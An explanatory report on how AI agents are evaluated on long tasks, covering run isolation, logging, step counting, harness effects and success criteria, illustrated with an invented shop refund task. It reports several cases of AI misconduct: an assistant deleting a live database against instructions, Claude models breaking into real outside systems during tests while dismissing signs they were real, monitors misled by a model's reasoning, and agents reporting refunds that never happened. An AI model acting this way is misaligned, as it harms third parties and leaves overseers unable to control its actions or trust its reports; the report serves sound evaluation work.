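# Evaluating AI agents on long tasks: recording runs, judging success and combining scores

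## What happens when an AI agent is tested

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it act over many steps. It can search a database, run a program or send a message, then use the result to choose its next action. A US government notice in the Federal Register (2026) similarly defines agent systems as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers and do research. Evaluating an agent means giving it tasks under controlled conditions, recording what it does, and turning the records into scores that people can compare or act on.

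Testing a model that only answers questions is simpler than testing an agent. The evaluator sends a question, the model returns an answer, and a person or a program marks it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes many earlier evaluations this way. ICLR Blogposts' *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Agent Evaluation* compares this kind of test to examining an engine, and testing an agent to judging the whole car under various driving conditions.

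An agent takes many actions before anyone grades its work. The result of each action shapes the next, so an early mistake can spread. For example, a customer-service agent that opens the wrong account may perform every later step correctly but apply it to the wrong customer.

Agents also change their surroundings, which a model answering exam questions does not. An agent that issues a refund by mistake, for example, moves money. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists an incident in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Evaluators normally run agents only on a copy of the system, which they can inspect afterwards instead of relying on the agent's own account of what it did.

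Finally, an agent can usually reach the goal in more than one way, and the test's designer may not have thought of them all. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, another large developer, describes a flight-booking problem on which the company's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The test marked the run as a failure, although in Anthropic's view the customer got a better solution than the expected one. The airline might disagree, so someone has to decide in advance whose idea of success the test will use.

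### The refund task

One invented task, "the refund task", will serve as the running example. A customer of an online shop has received an order of two items, a kettle for $40 and a lamp for $25, and wants to return the kettle. The agent works for the shop. It has the shop's written policy, and tools for looking up records and issuing refunds. To do the job properly it must:

1. find the customer's account from an email address;
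2. read the order, which shows both items and their delivery;
3. check the return policy, which covers delivered orders only and sends the money to the original means of payment or to a gift card the customer already has;
4. describe the refund to the customer and obtain a clear "yes";
5. refund $40, and not the $65 that the whole order cost;
6. report back to the customer.

Real tests contain very similar tasks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a shop with 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and gives agents 115 tasks to handle there. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent isn't shown. In one task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair. The shop's rules allow either the return or the exchange, but not both, so she wants to know how much each would save her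 and will take whichever saves more. To succeed, the agent must process only the return of the water bottle and include the figures 54.04 and 41.64 in its messages to her.

The benchmark's grading program compares the shop's database at the end of the conversation with the one correct final state, and searches the agent's messages for the required figures. The agent may look up anything and use any wording along the way. This method is quick and requires no subjective judgment, but Yao and colleagues point out that it can miss policy violations. An agent that issues the right refund without asking for confirmation breaks the policy but still passes, because the database ends in the correct state. In the refund task, item 4 is the one that an inspection of the shop's records would miss.

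τ-bench has grown since 2024. It now includes a telecom domain, in which the simulated customer has tools too and the agent must talk the customer through using them. Its maintainers have also revised it, yet *J-tau* (2026), which presents a Japanese counterpart, reports that some tasks remain unsolvable or lack a single fixed answer. Even a test built around one correct ending can get that ending wrong.

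### The parts of a test

A *task* is one test item, made up of a starting situation (here, the shop's records before the customer writes), an instruction and a success criterion. A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task. A *step* is usually one action and the observation that follows it, such as a request for an order's record and the record returned. The *trajectory* is the record of all the steps in a run, in sequence. A flawless run of the refund task might take six steps. If the agent mistypes the email address and has to search again, the run takes seven steps but can still reach the same result.

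The *outcome* is the state of the agent's environment at the end of the run, and it can differ from what the agent reports. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by saying "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Similarly, if the shop's refund tool returns an error and the agent still tells the customer that the money is on its way, the outcome is a failure even though the conversation reads like a success.

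A *grader* is a program, model or person that scores the run, and one task can have several. Anthropic describes an example evaluation in which a support agent handles a frustrated customer's refund. A program checks that the records show a resolved ticket and a processed refund. Another check confirms that the agent verified the customer's identity and kept the refund to $100 or less. A language model assesses the conversation for empathy and a clear explanation, and there is a limit of ten turns. Anthropic uses this example to show the available graders, and says most real evaluations would use fewer.

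Usage varies a good deal. Anthropic writes "trial" for a run and "transcript" for a trajectory. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts open AI models, treats "rollout", "trajectory" and "trace" as names for much the same thing. "Run" is the most confusing term, because some researchers use it for one pass through an entire set of tasks.

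### Why a score belongs to model and harness together

The *harness* is the software around the model that supplies tools, manages its context (the text the model receives at each step) and carries out its actions. Many papers call it the scaffold. A model needs a harness to work as an agent because, as Hugging Face explains, it keeps no memory between calls and relies on other software to execute the tool requests it writes. Anthropic also uses the term "evaluation harness" for the separate system that hands out tasks, records runs and calls the graders. From here on, "harness" alone means the software that forms part of the agent.

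In the refund task, the harness controls how much of the policy and the earlier conversation the model receives at each step. If it removes too much, the rule about confirmation may be gone by the time the model needs it. The harness also controls what happens when the refund tool times out and how many steps the run can take. OpenAI notes that a harness that preserves information and retries failed actions may let a model finish a task it never completes with a simpler harness. A weak harness can therefore hide an ability entirely, rather than just shift the score by a few points.

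Researchers disagree about how large the effect usually is. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 100 programming tasks. Changing the harness while keeping the same model moved the share of solved tasks by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, compared with only 2.5 to 5 points for changing the model within the same harness. The study's design favoured this result, because the researchers picked models with similar leaderboard scores and deliberately built very different harnesses, ranging from one with no retries or checks to one that checks every step and can roll back to an earlier state.

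Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in each of three harnesses in real use, then reran the same combinations with nothing changed, a control that most such comparisons lack. On the 45 hardest tasks of a programming benchmark, switching harnesses changed the result on a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning with nothing changed. No harness was best across the models, but the models differed widely, solving from 10 to 38 tasks. In a smaller experiment, reported in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o completed 10 of 15 τ-bench retail tasks in one harness and 6 in another. Chance may explain part of that gap, since a different model went from 11 to 13 on an unchanged rerun.

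The harness can still have a large effect with particular models, which Liu and Han's averages hide. With one model, the harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below both rivals. That model's replies sometimes exceeded the output limit, and OpenCode did not let it continue them. With another model, OpenCode scored 14 points above one of those rivals on the hardest tasks. Because the direction of the effect depends on the model, no fixed correction can remove it from a ranking of models.

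In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects rankings on 22 benchmarks. They scored reliability from 0 to 1, where a high value means that a ranking should stay mostly the same when the test conditions change. For rankings of fixed pairs of model and harness on new tasks of the same kind, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99. For rankings of models alone, which also have to hold when the harness changes, it was between 0.15 and 0.84. Even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by about 0.1 at most, because more tasks don't provide the missing information about other harnesses.

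So a result such as "70% of tasks completed" describes one model in one harness. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a test built on scientific workflows, calls a model's score "not meaningful unless its harness is specified". OpenAI recommends using the strongest credible harness to find out the best a model can do, and a shared harness, or a standard set of harnesses chosen beforehand, to compare models.

### From many steps to one number

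A small evaluation might run an agent five times on each of 100 tasks. If each run takes ten steps, that makes 5,000 steps. Readers usually want one number, so the evaluator has to combine results at three levels.

At the lowest level, an evaluation must turn the steps within a run into a score for that run. τ-bench ignores the individual steps and scores only the outcome, so a run gets either full credit or none. Anthropic advises partial credit for tasks with several components, reasoning that a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund has done meaningfully better than one that fails immediately.

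An agent's results vary between attempts at the same task, so a single run can mislead. *Scoring Metrics*, a manual page for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, describes several ways to combine repeated runs into one score. By default, the software averages the scores from each task's runs, but it can also keep the best score or estimate pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed.

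The software then combines the results for all the tasks in the test set, usually by averaging again. This average depends on the mix of tasks, and some evaluators prefer to report a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which they predict the agent will succeed at a given rate.

Averages also discard information at each level. Rabanser and colleagues observe that average success cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. A shop using the first agent could give those tasks to its staff, but with the second it would have to check everything. An average of passes and failures also doesn't distinguish a badly formatted reply from a deleted file.

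This report refers repeatedly to three scoring methods. Completion rate is the share of runs that meet the full success criterion, averaged over tasks. Discounting gives a success less credit the more steps the agent took to reach it. Worst-case scoring uses the lowest result in a group, instead of the average, as the group's score.

Different scoring methods can rank the same two agents differently. Suppose agent A completes the refund task in nine runs out of ten, taking 15 steps each time, and in the tenth sends $40 to a stranger. Agent B completes seven runs, taking six steps each time, and in the other three gives up and passes the customer to a human colleague. A has the higher completion rate, 90% to 70%. If each step takes 3% off the remaining credit, B moves narrowly ahead. Scoring each agent by its worst run also favours B, but only if the grader records harm, because a pass/fail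 grader would give zero to both the misdirected $40 and the handover.

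## Isolating and recording each run

Every score is calculated from records of individual runs. If the shop's database still contains changes from the previous run, or the log leaves out what the agent saw, no scoring formula can repair the damage afterwards. For each run, the evaluator should:

1. reset the environment to the task's starting state, which for the refund task means loading a fresh copy of the shop's records with the order delivered and nothing refunded;
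2. isolate the run, by giving it its own database, files and tool sessions and blocking any connection that the task doesn't need;
3. log everything the agent receives and does, in order, as it happens;
4. save the final state before the software deletes the environment, so that a grader can compare it with the starting state, and a corrected grader can do so again later.

### Why runs must not share a database

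Suppose an evaluator runs an agent five times on the refund task and forgets to reset the database between runs. In the first run, the agent refunds the kettle. In the second, it sees that the order has already been refunded, tells the customer so and stops. The database still contains exactly one refund of $40, so a grader that checks only the final state passes the second run even though the agent refunded nothing in it.

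Skipping resets can change the statistics a lot. Suppose the agent has a 60% chance of success from a clean start, and its failures leave the database unchanged. With proper resets, the expected completion rate is 60%, and the chance that all five runs pass is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Without resets, every run after the first success also passes. The expected completion rate rises to 87%, and the chance that all five pass rises to 60%, because it now depends only on the first run. If the grader requires a new refund in each run, skipping resets lowers the completion rate instead, to at most 20%, because only one of the five runs can pass.

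*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) requires that two attempts at a task share no database rows, cached tool state or side effects.

Resetting isn't meant to make the runs identical. In τ-bench, the database always responds to the same action in the same way, but Yao and colleagues note that the messages from the agent and the simulated customer vary. Repeated runs therefore measure how well the agent copes with that variation, including an occasional customer who explains things badly.

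The computing resources available to a run are also part of its starting conditions. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding benchmark, differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. Runs with separate databases could therefore still affect each other if they compete for memory on one machine.

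### When isolation failed

Isolating runs protects people outside the test as well as the statistics. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In the tests, the models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the exercise covered. The incidents involved seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours.

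Anthropic's explanation changed as it studied the logs. In July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents as closer to a harness and operational failure than to an alignment failure. The September assessment found that the models had also tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to risk harm to finish the task. Part of the evidence came from restarting models at chosen points in the logged runs and editing the information they saw. Stronger hints that the systems were real made little difference to one model, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Such experiments require logs complete enough to restart a run in the middle.

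The incidents were also hard to find. Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 runs but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other cases of similar severity. Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's logged reasoning afterward. They would have missed one of the incidents because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated.

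In its July account, Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs live would have helped reveal the fault sooner. An evaluator can check these routes by trying to reach an outside address from within the environment before the agent starts. Some tests need a connection, though. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), whose testers had deliberately given the model internet access. In such tests, safety depends on limits and monitoring instead of a closed network.

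### What the agent knows when it acts

The standard mathematical description of a run starts from the *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward R, and a rule P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent in an MDP sees the state, so it can choose its action from that alone.

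An agent handling a refund can't see the whole state. It doesn't know what an order contains until it looks, and it never sees the customer's private intentions. A *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP) allows for this by adding a set of observations O and a rule for which observation the agent receives after each action. At time t, the description uses:

- the hidden state sₜ, which includes all the shop's records and whatever the customer wants but hasn't said;
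- the observation oₜ, such as a customer's message or the result of a tool call;
- the action aₜ, which may be a message, a tool call or ending the run;
- the history hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), which is everything the agent has observed and done up to that point.

The agent chooses its action from the history, with probability π(aₜ | hₜ).

Papers often describe agent logs as "state-action pairs", but few logs record the hidden state at every step. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026), a paper on training agents, uses the phrase "state-action trajectory" for a problem it also calls partially observable. Its "state" summarises the current observation, the interaction history and the environment's feedback, so each pair consists of a history and an action. This is mathematically valid because one can treat every possible history as a state in a larger MDP. The wording causes problems when someone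 judges an action using information the agent didn't have.

For example, before the agent reads the order, it can't tell from its history whether the kettle has arrived or is still in transit. Looking up the order is sensible either way, but a grader that can see the database might call the lookup unnecessary because the kettle had already arrived. A log of database states alone would also be misleading. Lookups don't change the database, so the agent would appear to make no progress while it gathers the facts it needs.

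Numbering can cause a similar mistake. Li and colleagues use o₀ for what the agent sees before its first action. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (Qiu, Du and colleagues, 2026) writes the task separately and uses o₀ for the result of the first action. It also includes the agent's written reasoning in the history, and treats reasoning, action and observation as one step. A grader given "o₃ and a₃" would therefore get the observation from before the action under the first convention and the action's result under the second.

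### What counts as one step

By the usual definition of a step, a flawless run of the refund task has six. Suppose the agent opens the return policy with a tool. The same run then gives quite different counts in other units:

| Unit | What it covers in the refund task | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Token (a word or part of a word) | all the text the model produces | perhaps several hundred |
| Tool call | finding the account, reading the order, opening the policy, refunding | 4 |
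| Conversational turn | the agent's question and its final report | 2 |
| Subgoal segment | gathering the facts, obtaining a "yes", completing the refund | 3 |

Tokens are useful for measuring cost and for training, but a single token rarely means anything to a person reviewing the run. Tool calls are easy to count, although they leave out messages such as the request for confirmation. Conversational turns reflect the customer's experience but hide the work between replies, so ten lookups before a reply count the same as two. Subgoal segments don't depend on how the agent groups its actions, but someone has to decide where each one begins and ends.

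Many agents can request several tools at once, which complicates the count further. After finding the account, the agent could ask for the order and the policy together. It would still make four tool calls and learn the same facts, but the model would produce five responses instead of six. If each response is a step, every measure based on steps changes:

| Measure | Separate lookups | Batched lookups |
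|---|---|---|
| Steps | 6 | 5 |
| Credit for a success, with 3% off per step | 0.97⁶ = 0.83 | 0.97⁵ = 0.86 |
| Share of steps with an error, if one lookup is wrong | 17% | 20% |
| Success rate per step implied by 90% success per run | 98.3% | 97.9% |
| Result with a limit of five steps | stopped before the final report | completed |

Batching may save the customer some waiting, so a small reward for it can be reasonable. But the apparent fall in reliability per step comes only from how steps are counted. Reporting model responses and tool calls separately makes this visible.

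Log formats also differ in the unit they count. The Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF), from the evaluation framework Harbor, counts user messages as steps. The Go programming language project (2026) describes an ATIF step in its code as "a system prompt, a user message, or a complete agent turn". Under that definition, the flawless refund run has eight steps, because the customer's request and "yes" add two. Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, counts only top-level model responses as turns, which gives six for the same run.

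### Runs that don't form a single sequence

In a long run, the history can exceed what a model can process at once, so the harness has to shorten it. Anthropic distinguishes two methods. Compaction replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary, and the same agent continues. A context reset starts a fresh agent and gives it a structured account of the work so far. With either method, the agent then acts on a shortened version of the full history hₜ. If the summary leaves out the customer's "yes", the agent may sensibly ask again, even though the question looks foolish to someone reading the full history. The log should therefore keep both the full history and the text the model received.

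An example log from the Go project shows how this complicates the records. After three agent steps, the harness adds a step labelled "system" to mark a summary. That step points to three more files, in which the harness produces the summary, asks questions about it and answers them. The run then continues in a fifth file. The totals in the main file, 2,252 input tokens and 160 output tokens, cover only the three agent steps, so calculating the cost of the run requires adding the token counts from the other files.

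Adding up the steps in all the files would also be wrong. In a related Go project example, the summary file repeats earlier steps and flags them as copied. The copied steps have no token counts, so that tokens aren't counted twice.

Sub-agents make steps harder to count because several can work at once. Suppose a lead agent takes four steps, and two sub-agents working in parallel take three and four. The run contains 11 steps, but the longest chain of steps that must follow one another is eight. The total is a better guide to cost, and the length of the chain is a better guide to waiting time. The same work can also produce different step counts depending on how a tool records sub-agents. Inspect's turn count would omit their work if their model responses aren't at the top level. An ATIF exporter described in NVIDIA's *Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF)* keeps nested agents in the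 parent's trajectory, while the Go project's version of the format can also store them as separate trajectories.

Many monitoring tools record a run as a tree of "spans" rather than a single sequence. Each span covers one activity, such as a model response or a tool call. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, point out that the shape of this tree depends on how developers set up the recording as well as on what the agent did. Comparing two agents by span count is therefore risky unless the same tool recorded both in the same way.

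### What a log must contain

A good log lets someone else regrade the run, understand it and try to repeat it. It needs:

- the task, its version, the starting state and any limits on steps, time or tokens;
- the exact model, its settings, and the harness version, prompts and tools;
- the full input and output of each model call, including written reasoning where it is available;
- every tool call, with its arguments and the matching result or error;
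- all messages and tool calls in one order, with times;
- the final state and the reason the run ended;
- each score, and the details of any later correction.

Inspect's log format covers most of what needs recording. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, each log's header stores the task version, model settings, software versions, the exact revision of the code and whether the code had uncommitted changes. The record of each run holds messages, events, scores, token use, the state at the end of the run, and any limit that stopped it. A database kept outside Inspect may still need its own snapshot.

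The record also lists errors that led to a retry. Without that list, an agent could crash its own environment and get a second attempt without anyone noticing, and the score would not reflect the first failure. If someone changes a score, Inspect keeps the original and can record who changed it and why.

Complete logs can become very large. Each model call usually includes the conversation so far, so if every step adds one page, saving each input in full takes 55 pages for ten steps and 5,050 for a hundred. UK AISI's *Log Files* describes a newer storage method that saves repeated messages only once and compresses the result, making logs about ten times smaller on typical agent benchmarks. By default, Inspect saves the raw requests and responses for only the first few calls to each model, plus any errors, so an evaluator who wants all of them has to change a setting.

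Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* mainly records the trajectory. Each step has a number and a source, which is the system, the user or the agent. An agent's step can contain a message, reasoning, several tool calls, their results and the cost. Every tool call has an identifier that links it to its result, so batched calls don't get mixed up. Harbor also supplies a program that checks whether the numbering, links and times are valid. A file that passes these checks can still lack information needed for grading, because the format has no dedicated field for the database's final state. Times are also optional, and without them it may be impossible to tell which of two parallel actions came first.

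The refund task shows why the order matters. In one run, the agent asks, "Shall I refund $40 for the kettle?", the customer answers "yes", and the agent issues the refund. In another, the agent sends the same question and the refund request in a single response, so the customer answers "yes" after the refund has been issued. Both runs end with the same database contents, except perhaps for the recorded times. The messages are also the same, so a grader that receives only those would approve both runs. An ATIF log records the early refund in the same step as the question, one step before the "yes". A program can catch the violation by checking that the refund comes in a later step than the customer's answer.

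## Writing the success criterion

A log can show that an agent issued the refund before the customer said "yes". Someone still has to decide whether that makes the run a failure, and the rule that settles it is the *success criterion*. A criterion can go wrong by rejecting valid work or by passing bad work. The main kinds make different mistakes:

| Criterion | Suits | Valid work it may reject | Bad work it may pass |
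|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | questions with one short answer | "forty dollars" when the grader expects "40" | a lucky guess |
| Tests run on the product | programs | a working program with an unexpected file name | a program that works only on the test's inputs |
| Check of the final state | changes to records, files or bookings | a good ending that the author didn't foresee | a refund that the customer hadn't agreed to |
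| Rubric (a list of points to judge) | reports, conversations, designs | a good solution that skips a listed point | work that covers every point but is poor overall |
| Acceptance by a professional | commissioned work | sound work that isn't to the evaluator's taste | a polished product with a hidden fault |

### Reference answers and tests

A reference answer is the easiest criterion to apply, because a program only has to compare two values. It works best when the agent is very unlikely to guess the answer. Random guessing passes a quarter of four-option multiple-choice questions. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of professional computer work, uses exact answers mostly in cybersecurity tasks, where the agent has to recover a secret string it could hardly guess.

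A criterion that checks numbers usually needs a tolerance. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the agent simulates the moulding of a plastic part and reports pressures, times and weights. The grader gives credit for each figure within 1% of a hidden reference value. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated some of the figures instead of taking them from a finished simulation, and scored 0.476 out of 1. The grader would have given an estimate within 1% the same credit as a simulated figure.

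Tests work well for judging software because the grader can run the code. According to Anthropic, the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives the agent a reported bug in a real program. The repair passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the others, so the criterion also covers damage to code that already worked.

Tests can also depend on details that are missing from the instructions. Some Terminal-Bench tasks required a script without specifying where to save it, but the tests checked only one location. Anthropic recommends making everything the grader checks clear from the task description. The exact test inputs should stay hidden, though, or the agent could write a program that handles only those inputs.

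### Requiring every condition at once

A refund changes records, so the success criterion for a refund task has to cover both what should change and what shouldn't. Li and colleagues built ThinkingBox, a test environment for tasks that change records. They wrote 507 tasks for it in retail, travel booking, car insurance, IT support at an online bank, and IT and staff support at a consulting firm.

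Each task has starting records, a customer's goal, tools, rules for a simulated customer and hidden checks. The simulated customer holds back some facts until the agent asks for them. One retail scenario, in which the customer wants to change or refund part of an order, closely resembles the refund task.

After the run, a program extracts the *side effects*, which are the lasting changes that the agent made. Each check cᵢ then returns 1 or 0, and the verdict is their product:

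V = c₁ · c₂ · … · cₘ

The verdict is 1 only if every check passes. On average across 14 models, about 10% of failed runs included a change that went through but left the records wrong. In some of these runs, the agent reported success.

For the refund task, the verdict could be V = c₁ · c₂ · c₃ · c₄ · c₅, with these checks:

- c₁: the shop's records contain exactly one new refund, of $40 for the kettle;
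- c₂: that refund goes to the original means of payment or to a gift card the customer already has;
- c₃: no other record changed;
- c₄: no refund came before the customer's "yes";
- c₅: the final message correctly tells the customer about the $40 refund.

| Run | c₁ | c₂ | c₃ | c₄ | c₅ | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does everything properly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It also changes the customer's address | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
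| It asks and refunds in the same step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The refund tool fails, but the agent reports success | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| It does nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that does nothing passes two of the five checks, because it changes no other record and issues no early refund. Multiplying the check scores gives it 0, whereas averaging them would give it 40%.

The condition "no other record changed" needs a list of permitted changes. A proper refund changes the kettle's line in the order, the payment record and probably a few timestamps. If the list is too short, the check fails an agent that adds a harmless note to the customer's account. If the list permits any change to the order, an agent could cancel the lamp and still pass. Comparing databases also misses effects outside them, such as an email to the wrong customer, unless the test environment records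 those too.

The check on confirmation goes further than the checks in ThinkingBox's own retail tasks, which examine only the database and can therefore miss a refund issued too early, as τ-bench can. Li and colleagues' formula lets a check use the trajectory, but they removed tasks whose checks depended on the agent's tool-call sequence. Requiring a whole sequence would reject agents that reach the right result by another route. Check c₄ avoids this problem because it compares the times of only two events and allows the lookups in any order. A person or a language model may still have to decide whether "go on then" counts as a "yes".

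Thirty ThinkingBox tasks include yes/no questions about the agent's final reply to the customer. These cover required disclosures, confidentiality and whether the reply matches what the agent did.

Every extra check that a run must pass makes the success criterion stricter. If an agent passes each of five independent checks 95% of the time, it passes all five only 77% of the time. Mistakes in the checks also add up, so ten independent checks that each wrongly fail 1% of good runs would together reject nearly 10% of them. A condition therefore belongs in the criterion only if breaking it makes the whole run unacceptable.

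### Required conditions followed by graded quality

A refund is either right or wrong, but an animation or a machine part can vary in quality. Anthropic reports that Descript, whose agent edits videos, built its evaluations around "don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well". A run can fail outright if the agent breaks something, while how well the agent does the job is a matter of degree.

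Sun and colleagues combine the two in a pattern they call *gate-and-score*. It is the most common pattern in their benchmark, which contains 1,490 tasks from 55 fields, based on projects that professionals had completed. The score can be written as:

S = G · Q

G is 1 if the work meets every required condition and 0 otherwise. Q is a quality score between 0 and 1.

In one group of tasks, the agent programs a machine tool to cut a part. If the cutter collides with something in the simulation, the score is 0. Otherwise, the grader samples 10,000 points on the part's surface and compares them with a reference part:

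Q = 0.70 × (share of points within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share of points within 2 mm)

If 80% of the points are within 0.3 mm and all of them are within 2 mm, the part scores 0.56 + 0.30 = 0.86. If there is a collision, the part scores 0, no matter how accurate its shape is. This is reasonable because a real collision could wreck both the part and the machine.

When tasks are graded by degree, evaluators must decide what score counts as success. Sun and colleagues count a full pass only when the score is 1, and also report the mean score. On the 67 easiest tasks, GPT-5.5 had a full-pass rate of 38.1% and a mean score of 64.7% in the Codex harness. In the benchmark's own harness, the same model had a lower full-pass rate (32.8%) but a higher mean score (67.4%). The difference in passes is only three or four tasks and could be chance, but it shows that the choice of criterion can reverse the ranking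 of two harnesses.

The criterion should also cover runs that leave nothing to grade. *AgentTime* (2026), a study of whether agents can control their own running time, scores these runs 0, including those whose output disappeared when the run ended, which the test software may have caused.

A badly chosen requirement can cause good work to fail. In a music task, the agent turns a recording into an orchestral score and must hand over a PDF, a MIDI file and a screenshot of the notation software. Claude Opus 4.7 exported the MIDI file but apparently not the other two, so it scored 0 before the grader compared any notes. A musician would want the PDF but probably not the screenshot, which seems to serve mainly to show that the agent used the software. An agent that wrote an equally good score with a script would also fail the screenshot requirement, and agents on this benchmark often use scripts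 instead of graphical software.

When no program can measure quality, Sun and colleagues ask a language model narrow yes/no questions, such as whether a simplified 3D object keeps the original's outline. A program then combines the answers. Only 6.8% of the published task types use a model this way. Sun and colleagues base the questions partly on failures from trial runs, so the questions could miss unfamiliar kinds of failure.

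### Whether a client would accept the work

One animation task asks the agent to reproduce the movement in a 13.6-second video. Claude Opus 4.7 delivered about 4 seconds of subdued movement, which a client would probably have refused to pay for, and scored 0.43.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses client acceptance as the criterion. The benchmark has 240 freelance projects, including product designs, floor plans and animated advertisements. Each comes with the client's brief, the input files and the work a professional delivered, which took a median of 11.5 hours. The researchers first tried detailed rubrics but found that work could satisfy every point and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design.

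Instead, an evaluator compares the agent's work with the professional's and decides whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. To pass, the agent's work must meet the brief at least as well as the professional's. Three evaluators judge each project, usually taking less than 20 minutes each, and the majority decides. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*.

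In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a rate of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, or about 99 projects. Better harnesses and larger budgets may explain part of the rise. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives an intermediate result of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Agents in that round had over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise their drafts.

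In the 2025 study, the evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that they judged reliably, because almost every project failed. Two evaluators who each approved a random 3% of the projects would also agree about 94% of the time. Now that far more projects pass, agreement on borderline ones matters much more.

People can also miss hidden faults. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5's picture looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the agent's 3D model was crude and malformed. An evaluator had to open the 3D model to notice. Automated judges may be even easier to fool. One that the Center for AI Safety built more than doubled the measured automation rates of two newer AI models.

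The result also depends on whose standards the evaluators apply. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models averaged 65% on the group's rubric. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the group's standard for employees on any task, although Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82%. Two Claude models reached the level expected of a contractor when analysing a data centre.

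### Several right answers, or one that changes

Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on it. The company also recommends writing a reference solution that passes every grader, to prove that the task is solvable. This doesn't show that other valid solutions would pass, since an author's solution naturally fits the author's own criterion. A second expert's independent solution is a better test. If it fails, the criterion is probably too narrow. Grading a few deliberately bad solutions can then show what the criterion wrongly accepts.

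These checks are especially useful when every agent fails. Anthropic warns that a 0% pass rate over many runs usually means a broken task, yet most agents never get a full pass on Sun and colleagues' 38 hardest tasks. Professionals have completed those projects, so the work is possible, but that doesn't show whether another professional's version would score exactly 1.

One way to deal with several acceptable answers is to narrow the task until only one remains. Sun and colleagues reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" as a task, but accept reproducing an existing game, where a program can compare the copy with the original. Grading becomes more reliable, but the task now tests imitation instead of design.

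Otherwise, the criterion has to accept more than one answer, as c₂ does with the two permitted destinations for the refund. A grader that accepted only one final database would wrongly reject refunds to the other destination. Nobody could list every good travel itinerary, but a program can check an itinerary's dates, connections and total price.

A correct answer can also become outdated. Anthropic gives the example of research agents, whose sources keep changing. Putting a date in the question helps keep the answer stable, as in "What did this kettle cost on 1 June?" instead of "What does this kettle cost?"

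In a simulated shop, the evaluator can also set the clock to the same date for every run. Suppose the policy allowed returns for only 30 days after delivery. If the shop used the real date, the kettle would no longer qualify a month later, and the grader would start failing agents that correctly refused the refund.

When a task needs live information, a program can look up the correct answer during each run and save it with the score. If a price changes while the agent is working, the fairest rule may be to accept any price that was correct at some point during the run. Other tasks have results that take too long to appear. Mazeika and colleagues left out search-engine optimisation for this reason.

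Human standards may drift too. The professional work in the Remote Labor Index stays the same, but evaluators may assume a "reasonable client" would demand more as good-looking images become easier to make. To detect this, researchers could mix some old deliverables with new ones and have evaluators grade them all without knowing which are which.

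## Testing the grader before trusting its scores

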